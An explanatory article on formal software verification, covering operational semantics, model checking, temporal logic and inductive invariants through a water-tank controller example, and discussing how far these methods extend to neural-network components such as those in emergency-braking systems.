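# Transition Systems and Operational Semantics in Software Verification, and Their Limits for Learned Components

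## What a proof about software claims

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a program or circuit can and cannot do. An engineer describes the system and the requirement in notations with an exact meaning, then shows, usually with a tool, that no run of the system violates the requirement. Chip designers use these techniques routinely. Software engineers use them where a failure would be serious enough to justify the effort of a proof, as in avionics, medical systems or the core of a cloud service. For most of its history, formal verification dealt with systems whose rules were all written by people. Products such as cars now contain parts that learn their behaviour from examples, and researchers are studying how far the method applies to them.

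### Three inputs and one question

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes verification as taking three inputs: S, a model of the system; E, a model of its environment, meaning everything outside the system that can affect it; and Φ (phi), the property the system should have. The verifier determines whether S, running in E, satisfies Φ.

A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, or error trace, which is one run in which Φ fails. This makes a "no" easier to use than a "yes", because an engineer can replay the run and look for the fault. A "yes" is a claim about every run, including runs that nobody thought of, and it sometimes comes with a proof that others can inspect. The claim covers only S as modelled, E as described, and Φ as written.

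For ordinary software, S is the most straightforward of the three. Seshia and colleagues describe it as "a C program, or a circuit described in a hardware description language", and the modeller's main job is to shrink it to a manageable size. E is usually defined more loosely, as a process that may do anything within stated limits, including some things the real environment never does.

Testing establishes much less than a proof does, because each test shows only whether the program gave the right result in one run. Edsger Dijkstra stated the standard view in his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972*, that testing can show the presence of bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". He also wanted programmers to develop a program and its proof together, since writing the proof afterwards only adds to the work.

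Careful testing can miss bugs that lose data, as happened with Amazon's DynamoDB, a database launched in 2012. DynamoDB copies customers' data across several data centres and has to survive failures during the copying. The engineer who created its fault-tolerance mechanisms had tested them on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages, and had stress-tested the system for long periods on real hardware. He had also written informal proofs, which turned up several bugs. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, a 2015 article by Amazon engineers, reports that he then described the design in TLA+, a specification language, and ran a model checker on it, a program that explores every run of a model. The model checker found a sequence of failures and recovery steps that could lose data. The bug had passed through design reviews, code reviews and testing, and the shortest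 trace leading to it had 35 high-level steps.

The checker worked on a description of the design, though, not on the running code, and on an instance of limited size, which the engineer judged large enough to give high confidence. The description also had to include the environment. The Amazon engineers wrote down their assumptions (for example, a process that has not restarted still has its local state) and then added everything that might go wrong, from disk errors to the actions of human operators.

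Some of Amazon's later work goes further. Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* describes Firecracker, software that runs customers' virtual machines and has to protect the host computer from them. Its developers proved that key properties of the boundary between the two hold whatever the customer's machine attempts. In the terms above, E is an untrusted guest with no limits on its behaviour. For Cedar, Amazon's language for writing access permissions, the team proved security properties of an implementation in Dafny, a programming language built for proof, but the production version is in Rust. The team runs both versions on test inputs and compares the results, so the argument that the production version is secure depends on testing as well as proof.

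### States, steps and a water tank

Proofs of this kind need an exact definition of a run. A *state* (also called a configuration) is everything needed to determine what a system can do next. For a program, that means the code still to execute and the current values of the variables. A *step* leads from one state to another, and the rules of the programming language determine which steps a program text allows. A *trace* is the sequence of states in one run. A *specification* states precisely which traces are acceptable, and S satisfies Φ in E when every trace that S and E can produce together is acceptable under Φ.

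Take a tank with an inlet that a controller can switch on and off, and a drain through which people draw water. At each tick of a clock the controller reads the water level x and sets the inlet. The requirement is that the level stays between 3 and 7:

3 ≤ x ≤ 7, in every state of every trace.

Here S is the controller, E is the tank together with whoever draws water from it, and Φ is the pair of bounds. A run in which the level goes 5.0, 5.8, 6.6, 6.1 is acceptable so far. A run that goes 5.0, 6.2, 7.1 has failed at its third state, and nothing that happens later can change that. Requirements whose violations always show in a finite trace are called *safety properties*. "The level eventually returns to 5" is a *liveness property*, because however long an observer has waited, the level may still return.

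Even this small example needs E. If the level x is 3.2 and the drain can remove half a unit more per tick than the inlet can add, no controller can guarantee that x stays above 3. A proof therefore has to assume a bound on the outflow and specify the levels at which a run may begin. There are infinitely many starting levels between 3 and 7, so a tester can't try them all, but a proof covers every one.

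### A rule that nobody wrote

A hand-written tank controller would contain a line comparing x with some threshold. Someone chose the threshold and could explain why. A *learned component* has no such line, since its behaviour depends on parameters that came out of training. The usual kind is a neural network, which is a stack of layers. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, defines a layer by a table of numbers A (the weights), a list of numbers b (the biases) and a function f (the activation function). The layer turns an input list x into an output list y by the formula

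y = f(Ax + b).

For a tank controller whose only input is the water level, x in the first layer would have a single entry. In general, a layer computes each output by adding a bias to a weighted sum of its inputs, zᵢ = bᵢ + aᵢ₁x₁ + … + aᵢₘxₘ, and applying f to the result. A common choice for f is ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network consists entirely of such layers, with the output of each serving as the input of the next.

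A person can sometimes work out the rule a network computes from its weights. Bollig gives a two-layer network with inputs x₁ and x₂ whose first layer computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂). The second layer adds the first two results and subtracts the third. Since ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) equals x₂, the output is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is the larger of the two inputs.

He then keeps the layout but uses less tidy weights, such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, which make it much harder to tell what the network computes. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. These three tests suggest that it computes approximately the maximum, but a short argument about all inputs refutes this. The three values in the middle come out of ReLU, so they are never negative, and the last layer multiplies them by 0.24, 0.84 and 0.97 and then adds 0.07. The output therefore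 can never be below 0.07. For −5 and −3, the network returns 0.07, although the maximum is −3.

*Training* sets the network's weights. It starts from more or less arbitrary numbers, runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating these steps many times. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) trained one such network to spot cows on the road for a simulated car. They trained it on 80% of their 1,000 road images, and it reached an accuracy of 0.95 on the other 200, which means about ten mistakes. People chose the examples, the eight layers and the measure of error, but nobody wrote a rule for distinguishing a cow from a shadow or a rock, and the resulting file contains no such rule.

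### Written and trained parts in one brake

The cow detector is part of an automatic emergency braking system, which looks for obstacles ahead of a car and brakes if the driver does not. Dreossi and colleagues' main example is a more detailed system of the same kind, which combines ordinary control logic with a trained network. The control logic computes the time to collision and some safety indices, and switches between four modes: safe, warning, braking and collision mitigation. Radar measures the distance to obstacles up to 30 metres away. Beyond that range, the system relies on a camera and a trained image classifier, and it enters warning mode when the classifier detects a car ahead.

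The one-line requirement is that the distance to the obstacle always stays above zero. The input space includes starting speeds up to 40 miles per hour, starting distances up to 60 metres, and every colour picture of 1000 by 600 pixels, of which there are 256 to the power of 1,800,000.

To find out where the classifier matters, Dreossi and colleagues first ran the model with a classifier that is always right, then with one that is always wrong. Some combinations of speed and distance were safe with the first but led to a crash with the second, so the outcome there depends on the classifier. They then searched these combinations using AlexNet, a widely used image network. At a starting speed of 25 miles per hour and a distance of 40 metres, with a dim picture showing the stopped car in the middle of the road, AlexNet failed to detect the car and the system did not prevent the collision. The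 same thing happened at 27 miles per hour and 45 metres. When the researchers moved the pictured car to the side and changed nothing else, the system avoided it. Other mistakes did not cause a collision. At 28 miles per hour and 50 metres, for example, the brakes still worked in time.

Those results are all counterexamples. Dreossi and colleagues looked for counterexamples because they thought one could not expect to prove a system correct when its model may combine strongly nonlinear physics with black-box parts.

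*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a second braking system, SMIRK, an open-source demonstrator that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. It consists of five Python modules and two trained models. One Python module computes the time to collision from radar data and raises the alarm when it falls below four seconds. One trained model then decides whether the camera picture contains a pedestrian, and the other decides whether the picture is too unlike the training data to trust. Another Python module applies common-sense checks, such as that pedestrians are on the ground. The whole system is required to brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A verifier can follow the time-to-collision calculation line by line, but no line of code defines "pedestrian", and writing a definition is difficult even as a requirement.

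Yet nothing in such a system is vague once it runs. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses emergency braking as a benchmark for a verification tool, and there the state is just two numbers, the distance d to a stopped obstacle and the speed v. Each step computes the next pair:

d⁺ = d − vδ and v⁺ = v − aδ, with δ = 0.05.

The car has to stop before its distance d reaches zero. If d is 40 and the speed v is 20, the next distance is 39. The deceleration a depends on the output of a trained controller that works from an image. The camera is also a trained network, which produces the image from d and four small numbers that may change at every step. Once d, v, those four numbers and the weights are fixed, only one next state is possible, and a patient person could compute it by hand.

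Bollig argues that neural networks, though not written the way people write programs, also "follow a precise sequence of instructions" and are in principle open to formal verification. A trace requires only states and steps, and a trained network's steps are as definite as those of any Python module. This leaves the question of which parts of the method training takes away.

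## From program text to transition system

Most programmers learn what a language does from a prose manual, but proving something about every run of a program requires the same information in a form that a person or a tool can calculate with. *Operational semantics* provides this by defining a language through the steps its programs take.

### Configurations and transitions

Gordon Plotkin's 1981 lecture notes, *A Structural Approach to Operational Semantics*, begin by defining a *transition system* as a pair ⟨Γ, →⟩, where Γ is a set of configurations and → is a relation between them. The notation γ → γ′ means the system can go from γ to γ′ in one step. Γ may be infinite, and a configuration may have several successors or none.

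A *terminal transition system* ⟨Γ, →, T⟩ adds a set T of final configurations, which have no outgoing transitions. A configuration outside T can also have no outgoing transitions, and Plotkin calls such a configuration *stuck*.

A *labelled transition system* ⟨Γ, A, →⟩ adds a set A of actions, and each transition consists of a configuration, an action and a next configuration. The action can represent an event inside the system or an exchange between the system and its environment.

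Plotkin credited the basic idea to others. He traced its use in defining programming languages to Peter Landin and the Vienna group, who had described languages with abstract machines, and he thought the labels came from Keller, who published on the verification of parallel programs in 1976. In *The origins of structural operational semantics*, Plotkin (2004) dates the development of his own method to the early 1970s. It began with simple functional languages and gradually came to cover parallel ones.

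Whoever writes the rules decides what counts as one step, and Plotkin considered it part of the method to "choose steps of the appropriate 'size'". His example is the sum (1 + (2 + 3)) + (4 + 5). An older kind of abstract machine, which keeps intermediate results on one stack and pieces of program on another, needs 13 transitions to reach 15. Only four of these are additions, and the others mostly move symbols around. Plotkin's rules take four transitions, one for each addition. Step size also affects verification. If one step of a tank model covered an hour, the tank could overflow and recover within a step, and no trace would show it. Very small steps avoid this problem, but they multiply the states a verifier has to consider.

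### A small language and its rules

Plotkin's example language has whole numbers from zero upwards, variables, and a few kinds of command. Without the command that does nothing, its grammar for commands is:

c ::= v := e | c; c | if b then c else c | while b do c

Here v is a variable, e an arithmetic expression such as x + 1, and b a condition such as x = 6. The commands inside a sequence, an *if* or a *while* can be of any kind.

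A configuration is written ⟨c, σ⟩, with c for the remaining command and σ for the *store*, the current values of the variables. A program that has finished leaves only a store, so the final configurations are bare stores. Two more pieces of notation are needed: σ[n/v] is the store σ with the value of v changed to n, and →* means any number of steps, including none. The rules are then:

```
Assign        ⟨e, σ⟩ →* ⟨n, σ⟩
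              ─────────────────────────────────────────
              ⟨v := e, σ⟩ → σ[n/v]

Seq-1         ⟨c, σ⟩ → ⟨c′, σ′⟩
              ─────────────────────────────────────────
              ⟨c; d, σ⟩ → ⟨c′; d, σ′⟩

Seq-2         ⟨c, σ⟩ → σ′
              ─────────────────────────────────────────
              ⟨c; d, σ⟩ → ⟨d, σ′⟩

If-true       ⟨b, σ⟩ →* ⟨true, σ⟩
              ─────────────────────────────────────────
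              ⟨if b then c else d, σ⟩ → ⟨c, σ⟩

If-false      ⟨b, σ⟩ →* ⟨false, σ⟩
              ─────────────────────────────────────────
              ⟨if b then c else d, σ⟩ → ⟨d, σ⟩

While-true    ⟨b, σ⟩ →* ⟨true, σ⟩
              ─────────────────────────────────────────
              ⟨while b do c, σ⟩ → ⟨c; while b do c, σ⟩

While-false   ⟨b, σ⟩ →* ⟨false, σ⟩
              ─────────────────────────────────────────
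              ⟨while b do c, σ⟩ → σ
```

These are *inference rules*. Whenever the premise above the bar holds, so does the conclusion below it. The letters stand for any command, expression or store of the right kind. Seq-1 means that if one step of c leaves c′ to do and changes the store from σ to σ′, then one step of "c; d" leaves "c′; d" to do and changes the store in the same way. A transition belongs to the language exactly when it follows from the rules.

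Expressions have their own small rules, such as those for looking up a variable or adding two numbers. The Assign rule treats the whole evaluation of e as one step. Plotkin remarks that he could just as well have chosen otherwise.

Writing rules also forces decisions that a prose manual can leave vague. Plotkin lists four ways to evaluate "b or b′", and they can give different results. When x is 0, the condition (x = 0) or (x − 1 = 2) contains 0 − 1, which has no value under the rules because the language has no negative numbers. The program gets stuck if the rules require both sides to be evaluated, but the condition is true if they allow evaluation to stop at the first true side. Either choice is reasonable, but a proof about the program must use the one specified in the language's rules.

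### One pass of the tank controller

In this language, a hand-written controller for the water tank could be:

```
while true do
  (if m = 0 then (if x = 6 then m := 1 else x := x + 1)
            else (if x = 3 then m := 0 else x := x − 1))
```

The variable x is the water level, now in whole units, and m is the mode, 0 for filling and 1 for letting the level fall. For now, the program includes the tank, so x := x + 1 stands for one tick of filling and x := x − 1 for one tick of draining. The run starts with x = 3 and m = 0, written (3, 0).

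Let W be the whole program, B the body of its loop, and F the filling branch, "if x = 6 then m := 1 else x := x + 1". The first pass through the loop takes four steps:

```
  ⟨W, (3,0)⟩
→ ⟨B; W, (3,0)⟩             by While-true
→ ⟨F; W, (3,0)⟩             by If-true, then Seq-1
→ ⟨x := x + 1; W, (3,0)⟩    by If-false, then Seq-1
→ ⟨W, (4,0)⟩                by Assign, then Seq-2
```

Each step has a short proof. In the third step, x is 3, so the condition x = 6 evaluates to false and If-false gives ⟨F, (3,0)⟩ → ⟨x := x + 1, (3,0)⟩. Seq-1 takes this transition as its premise, with W as the second command, and its conclusion is the third step. In the fourth step, x + 1 evaluates to 4 and Assign changes the store to (4,0). The assignment is then complete, so Seq-2 applies and only W remains.

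Every later pass has the same four steps: the loop, two conditionals and an assignment. The program goes through 32 configurations before it returns to the first. Since the store changes only at the end of a pass, the three configurations in the middle add no new values of x or m. Anyone interested only in the level can therefore drop them and treat a whole pass as one step, keeping the states at the loop head. Eight remain:

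(3,0) → (4,0) → (5,0) → (6,0) → (6,1) → (5,1) → (4,1) → (3,1) → (3,0)

The run never ends, but it visits only the states in this ring. The level is between 3 and 6 in all of them, so the program meets the requirement 3 ≤ x ≤ 7. Most programs have far too many states to list, so their proofs usually rely on an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves.

The result depends on the starting state. From (2, 1), the level falls to 1 and then to 0, because the test x = 3 never succeeds. The next assignment requires the value of 0 − 1, so the program is stuck. Plotkin adds a special configuration called *error* and rules that lead to it from such cases, so that no configuration of the language is stuck.

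### Why the steps have to be small

The rules above are *small-step* rules. *Big-step* rules instead relate a program directly to its result, and ⟨c, σ⟩ ⇓ σ′ means that c, started in store σ, finishes in store σ′. Slides from the University of Cambridge credit this style to Milner and Kahn. Its rule for a sequence has two premises:

```
⟨c, σ⟩ ⇓ σ′     ⟨d, σ′⟩ ⇓ σ″
─────────────────────────────
⟨c; d, σ⟩ ⇓ σ″
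```

Big-step rules work well for determining what a program computes, or whether an optimised version computes the same thing. But the relation they define is only a set of programs paired with their results, as described in lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, so it contains nothing about the intermediate steps.

The tank controller has no result under the big-step rules. Deriving one for W from (3, 0) requires a result for W from (4, 0), which requires one from (5, 0), and so on round the ring, so there is no finite derivation. The program "while true do x := x + 1" has no finite derivation either, so the big-step rules do not distinguish the two programs, even though the controller keeps the tank within its limits forever and the other program, starting from 3, reaches level 8 in its fifth pass.

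Separate big-step rules can cover runs that never end. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, originally used such rules for its version of C. It later switched to small-step rules, in a version that also covered *goto*, according to slides from the University of Edinburgh.

Concurrent programs are a second difficulty. Suppose one program executes "x := 1; y := x" while another executes "x := 2". If each runs to completion before the other starts, y ends up as 1, whichever goes first. But if the second program runs between the first one's two assignments, y ends up as 2. Big-step rules that treat each program as a single step from start to finish cannot produce this outcome. Small-step rules can, with one extra rule that lets either program take the next step.

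### Joining a program to its environment

The survey *Structural Operational Semantics* (Aceto, Fokkink and Verhoef, 1999) gives the labelled form of that extra rule as its typical example of a transition rule. If s can go to s′ by action a, then the combination s ∥ t can go to s′ ∥ t by action a. A matching rule lets t move while s stays where it is. The result is *interleaving*, in which the actions of the two systems can occur in any order.

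Systems that communicate also need *shared* actions, which both perform at the same moment:

```
s –a→ s′     t –a→ t′
──────────────────────     (a is a shared action)
s ∥ t –a→ s′ ∥ t′
```

The interleaving rules then apply only to actions that are not shared. In an example from Imperial College London's *Parallel Composition "||"*, process A repeats the actions a and x while process B repeats b and x. They share x, so each round is either a, b, x or b, a, x. In another example, cars share a garage. After one car enters, the garage's next action must be that car's exit, so a second car has to stay outside even though its own description doesn't require this.

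With these rules, the tank and its controller can be separate systems. The tank's states are levels, and at level n it can take fill(n), which leads to n + 1, drain(n), which leads to n − 1, or hold(n), which leaves the level unchanged. The controller's states are the two modes. In mode 0 it can take fill(n) for every n except 6, and hold(6), which leads to mode 1. In mode 1 it can take drain(n) for every n except 3, and hold(3), which leads back to mode 0. All these actions are shared. At (3, 0) the only action both systems can take is fill(3), which leads to (4, 0), and continuing from there gives the same ring of eight states as before.

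Suppose the controller stays the same, but people can also draw a unit of water between ticks. The tank gets an unshared action, draw, which lowers any level above zero by one. From (3, 0) a draw leads to (2, 0), which violates the requirement. A draw at (3, 1) is worse, because it leads to (2, 1), and the controller continues to drain the tank because it tests only whether the level *equals* 3. Testing for "3 or less" would fix the second problem, but fixing the first requires a higher threshold and a limit on how much people can draw.

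The modeller has to decide which actions to share, and it is easy to choose wrongly. If draw were a shared action and the controller had no transition for it, no draw could ever happen in the combined system. The proof would then succeed, even though people can draw water from a real tap without any action by the controller. The modeller therefore has to check that the program never blocks an action that belongs to its environment.

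### Rules for real languages

Plotkin's language fits on one page, while the Edinburgh slides put the specification of C at around 160 pages, or 400 with the libraries. CompCert contains one of the most complete formal versions of that specification. Its *Module Csem* defines the steps of C programs inside a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs. CompCert links each variable to a block of memory, because C programs can manipulate memory addresses and a plain table of variables and numbers would not be enough as a store.

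As of version 3.17, released in February 2026, CompCert accepts almost all of the 2011 C standard. According to AbsInt, which sells the compiler, the functions setjmp and longjmp (which jump out of several nested calls at once) are not guaranteed to work, and irregular *switch* statements need a special option. The formal part grew to fully cover floating-point arithmetic in 2012 and bit fields, which pack several small values into one word of memory, in 2021.

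CompCert defines a program's observable behaviour as a trace of its input and output operations and its accesses to "volatile" memory (memory that something outside the program may read or change), together with whether and how the program ends. This definition excludes running time and memory use, so these rules could support a proof that the tank controller sends the right commands to the inlet, but not that it sends them in time.

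CompCert also has rules for the machine code it produces, which formalise the relevant parts of the PowerPC, ARM, RISC-V and x86 processor manuals. RISC-V also has an official formal model of its instruction set, written in Sail, a language made for this purpose. A second formal semantics of C uses the K framework, which generates tools such as an interpreter from a language's rules. WebAssembly, the low-level code that web browsers run, has had formal rules in its official specification from the beginning.

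Proofs about C are more delicate because the standard leaves the effect of some operations undefined, such as following an invalid pointer or evaluating i + i++, which reads and changes i in no fixed order. In a transition system, a program that reaches such an operation is stuck. Leroy (2012), in *Mechanized semantics for compiler verification*, counts this "going wrong" as a third kind of behaviour, alongside terminating and running forever. Plotkin's *error* configuration would be a safe way to end such a run, but the C standard does not require one. CompCert's reference interpreter, which follows the formal rules, stops and reports the problem, but according to the CompCert manual the compiled program may crash or continue with any other behaviour.

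Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) explain in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* that the compiler's guarantee therefore covers only programs that run without undefined behaviour. Anyone proving a property of a C program must also prove that no run gets stuck. Even code thought to be portable can fail this requirement. In *CompCert gets a safe interpreter mode*, Cuoq (2011) recalls a supposedly portable memory-copying function that began by moving one of its pointers back by one, which is already undefined if the pointer is at the start of its block.

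Formal versions of C also differ in what they leave undefined. When a signed integer becomes too large, the standard leaves the result undefined, but in CompCert the number wraps around to the other end of its range. A proof that relies on the wrap-around holds for CompCert's C and may fail with another compiler. WebAssembly avoids most of these problems because an access outside the program's memory causes a *trap*, which stops execution in a defined way, much like Plotkin's *error*.

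### Proofs that follow the text

Plotkin complained that the older abstract machines "have a tendency to pull the syntax to pieces". His rules leave the program text whole and define the steps of a compound command in terms of the steps of its parts. This permits *structural induction*, in which one proves a property of all commands by proving it for assignments and then for each kind of compound command, assuming it holds for the smaller commands inside.

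One of his examples is that executing a command c cannot change a variable v that never appears on the left of an assignment in c. An assignment changes only the variable on its left, which is not v. In a sequence, both commands leave v unchanged by assumption. An *if* executes one of its two branches, and the assumption covers both. A *while* loop needs a second induction, on the length of the run, because its body may execute many times. CompCert's developers reason the same way when they show that the compiler translates a + b correctly, assuming that it translates a and b correctly.

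Suppose the tank controller kept its thresholds 3 and 6 in variables lo and hi. Neither would appear on the left of an assignment in the loop body, so no pass through the loop could change them. We can know this without running the program or listing its states, and it holds for every choice of thresholds.

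## Proving properties of a transition system

The tank controller's ring has only eight states, few enough to check its requirement by eye. *Model checking* automates that inspection. A model checker takes a transition system and a formula, searches the states, and either confirms that every run satisfies the formula or returns a run that does not. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and, independently, Joseph Sifakis in France introduced the method in the early 1980s.

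### Labels and formulas

A transition system alone does not record which facts are true in each state. In *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) add this information with a *Kripke structure*, which consists of a set of states S, a relation R containing the steps, and a labelling L that lists the simple facts true in each state. Every state must have at least one successor, so every run is infinite. In *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*, Vardi treats a finished program as repeating its last state forever.

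For the tank, S contains the eight states at the loop head. Three labels are enough here: *ok* for 3 ≤ x ≤ 7, *full* for x = 6 and *filling* for m = 0. The state (6,0) has all three labels, and (4,1) has only *ok*.

Requirements are then formulas about the labels along a run. *Linear temporal logic*, or LTL, extends "and", "or" and "not" with operators for time. G p means that p holds now and always, F p that p holds now or eventually, and X p that p holds in the next state. Four formulas for the tank are:

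```
G ok                                 the level is always between 3 and 7
F full                               the level reaches 6 eventually
G ((full and filling) → X not filling)
                                     after filling to 6, the controller
                                     changes mode in the next pass
G F full                             the level is 6 infinitely often
```

The order of the operators matters. G F full means that at every moment there is a later moment when the level is 6. F G full means that from some point on the level stays at 6, which is false for this controller.

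According to Clarke and colleagues, LTL can't express "p holds at moments 0, 2, 4 and so on", which hardware engineers sometimes need for counting clock cycles. An LTL formula must also hold on every run, so it can't express that a system can always be restarted, even if it never is. *Computation tree logic*, or CTL, can express this because it has separate operators for "in every future" and "in some future".

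### Safety and liveness

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave general definitions of these two kinds of requirement. They treat a property as a set of infinite state sequences, and a program has the property if all its runs are in the set.

P is a safety property if every sequence outside P has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a sequence in P. For example, G ok is a safety property. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be extended to a sequence in P, as with G F full. Both definitions allow any extension, including ones that no tank could produce.

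Many requirements combine safety and liveness. "The controller keeps filling until the level reaches 6" means that it doesn't stop filling too early, which is safety, and that the level does reach 6, which is liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a property P, let P̄ be the set of sequences whose finite beginnings can all be extended to a sequence in P. P̄ is a safety property. Let L contain every sequence that is in P or outside P̄. The sequences in both P̄ and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning can be extended to a sequence in L. If it can't be extended to a sequence in P, all its continuations are outside P̄ and therefore in L.

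Alpern and Schneider's proof used Plotkin's topological description of safety and liveness. Plotkin was unhappy with the definition of liveness because the combination of two liveness properties may not be a liveness property. "The level eventually stays at 3 forever" and "the level eventually stays at 6 forever" are both liveness properties, but no run can satisfy both. The distinction between safety and liveness is still useful because they require different proofs. A safety proof identifies something that never changes, and a liveness proof identifies something that can't keep decreasing forever.

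### Searching the reachable states

To prove G ok, it is enough to show that every *reachable* state is ok. The search works as follows:

1. Put the start states in a set and check them.
2. Compute all successors of the states added in the last round.
3. Add those that are not in the set yet, recording for each one the state it came from.
4. If one of them violates the requirement, follow the records back to the start and return that path as the error trace.
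5. If the round added nothing, stop, because the requirement holds. Otherwise go back to 2.

For the tank, the search starts with (3,0). The first seven rounds add one state each, from (4,0) to (3,1). The eighth produces only (3,0), which is already in the set, so the search ends with eight states, all of them ok.

If people can draw water between ticks, the first round also produces the bad state (2,0), and the checker returns the trace (3,0), (2,0). The search moves outwards one step at a time, so it finds a shortest trace to a bad state. Some early checkers did not return such counterexamples. Michael Browne added them to one called MCB in 1984, and according to Clarke and colleagues, some people now use model checkers just for this feature.

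### Liveness as a search for a cycle

A run violates G F full if the level is never 6 from some point on, which is written F G not full. No single state violates the formula, so the search has to look for a violating run. A finite system that has such a run also has one that ends in a cycle, because an infinite run must eventually return to a state it has already visited.

Vardi and Wolper (1986), in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification*, turned this idea into a general method. They translate a formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the labels of a run one state at a time. Vardi gives the automaton for formulas of the form F G p. With "not full" for p, it has two states:

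- State 0 is the start. Here the automaton can read anything and stay. If the label is "not full", it can also move to state 1.
- State 1 is the *accepting* state. The automaton stays there as long as it reads "not full", and has no move at all when it reads "full".

The automaton accepts a run if it can read the whole run while visiting state 1 infinitely often. Moving to state 1 amounts to a guess that the level will never be 6 again. Automata with this acceptance rule are called *Büchi automata*.

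The checker runs the tank and the automaton together, which gives 8 × 2 = 16 pairs of states. A violating run exists exactly when some pair containing the accepting state 1 can be reached from the start and also from itself. The pairs with state 0 form a cycle, but state 0 is not accepting. Once the automaton is in state 1, the tank reaches level 6 within six passes, and the automaton then has no move. The search therefore finds no accepting cycle, which proves G F full.

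With draws allowed, someone could take out one unit after every tick of filling. The tank then alternates between (3,0) and (4,0) forever, the automaton stays in state 1, and the checker returns this loop as a counterexample. Every level in the loop is within the limits, so a check of G ok could not have reported it. To rule out this run, the modeller needs an assumption about the people who draw the water.

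This takes time proportional to the size of the system, multiplied by a factor that can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. Vardi considers this reasonable, since specifications are usually short. Translating the *negated* formula directly avoids a second exponential, which could arise from building the automaton for the original formula and then reversing what it accepts.

### Too many states

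The size of the system is a more serious problem. Ten separate tanks with eight states each have 8¹⁰ combined states, just over a billion. A system of n parts with m states each can have mⁿ states, and an n-bit counter has 2ⁿ. This growth is called *state explosion*.

A program that reads two 32-bit sensor values may receive any of 2⁶⁴ combinations, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A checker that examined a billion states per second would need more than 580 years for all of them. The tank controller would still have only eight states reachable from (3,0) if x and m were 32-bit variables. Clarke and colleagues wrote in 2009 that listing states one by one may be adequate for systems with about a million states. They also noted that no algorithm avoids the state explosion in the worst case if a standard conjecture about the difficulty of computation holds.

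Filling tank A and then tank B leads to the same combined state as filling B and then A, so a checker can often explore only one order. This technique is called *partial order reduction*, and it helps most with concurrent software, whose parts run without a common clock.

A larger gain comes from describing sets of states without listing them. The formula 3 ≤ x ≤ 6,000,000 is only slightly longer than 3 ≤ x ≤ 6, but it describes a much larger set. In 1987 Kenneth McMillan realised that a model checker could work on such descriptions and compute all the successors of a set in one operation. He represented the sets with *binary decision diagrams*, graphs that test the bits of a state in a fixed order and store identical parts only once. The first examples had more than 10²⁰ states, and later refinements handled more than 10¹²⁰.

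The drawback is that the time and memory needed become hard to predict. Chan, Anderson and colleagues point out in *Improving Efficiency of Symbolic Model Checking* that the limit becomes the size of the diagrams rather than the number of states, and that this size depends on the structure of the system. It also depends heavily on the order of the bits, and a good order is hard to find. For the middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers, the diagram grows exponentially with n in every order.

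*Bounded model checking* limits the length of the runs instead. For a depth k, it builds one large formula:

start(s₀) and step(s₀, s₁) and … and step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) and (bad(s₀) or … or bad(sₖ))

A program called a *SAT solver* then searches for values that make the logical formula true, and any solution is an error trace. Clarke and colleagues report a circuit with 9,510 memory elements and 9,499 inputs. Its formula had four million variables, and the solver found the shortest bug, of length 37, in 69 seconds.

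If there is no solution, the result covers only runs of up to k steps. Suppose someone typed 8 instead of 6 as the tank's upper threshold. The level would first exceed 7 in the fifth pass, so a check to depth 4 would find nothing wrong. The check proves the property only when k is large enough to cover every reachable state. For the correct tank, k = 7 is enough, but for a large circuit the required k is hard to compute.

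### Invariants

An invariant avoids both the list of states and the limit on depth. In the notation of *Verifying Reachability Properties in Markov Chains via Incremental Induction* (2019), with I for the start states, T for the steps and F′ for F in the next state, F is an *inductive invariant* if:

I ⟹ F  and  F ∧ T ⟹ F′

In words, F holds at the start and every step preserves it, so F holds in every reachable state. If F also implies the requirement, then the requirement holds in every reachable state too, and we can prove this by reasoning about only one step at a time.

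The obvious candidate for F is the tank's requirement, 3 ≤ x ≤ 7. It holds in every reachable state, but it is not inductive. The state (7,0) satisfies F. In that state the controller is filling and x is not 6, so it executes x := x + 1 and moves to (8,0), which violates F. No run reaches (7,0), but the second condition covers every state that satisfies F, reachable or not. A state like (7,0) is called a *counterexample to induction*. It shows that F is too weak, not that the program is wrong.

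The stronger condition 3 ≤ x ≤ 6 excludes it. The start state (3,0) satisfies this condition, and there are four cases for a step:

| Mode | Level before | Level after |
|---|---|---|
| filling (m = 0) | 3, 4 or 5 | 4, 5 or 6 |
| filling (m = 0) | 6 | 6, and the mode changes |
| draining (m = 1) | 4, 5 or 6 | 3, 4 or 5 |
| draining (m = 1) | 3 | 3, and the mode changes |

The level after the step is between 3 and 6 in every case, so 3 ≤ x ≤ 6 is inductive. Since it implies 3 ≤ x ≤ 7, it proves the requirement.

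Proving a stronger statement is easier here because each step can start from a stronger assumption. The proof also takes little work, even for a large system. If the thresholds were 3 and 6,000,000, the ring would have almost twelve million states, but the table would still have four rows.

Finding the right strengthening is the hard part. *Efficient Verification of Multi-Property Designs* (2017) notes that if a property Q holds, some condition G always exists that makes "Q and G" inductive. G can always describe exactly the reachable states, but the invariant was supposed to avoid the need to compute them.

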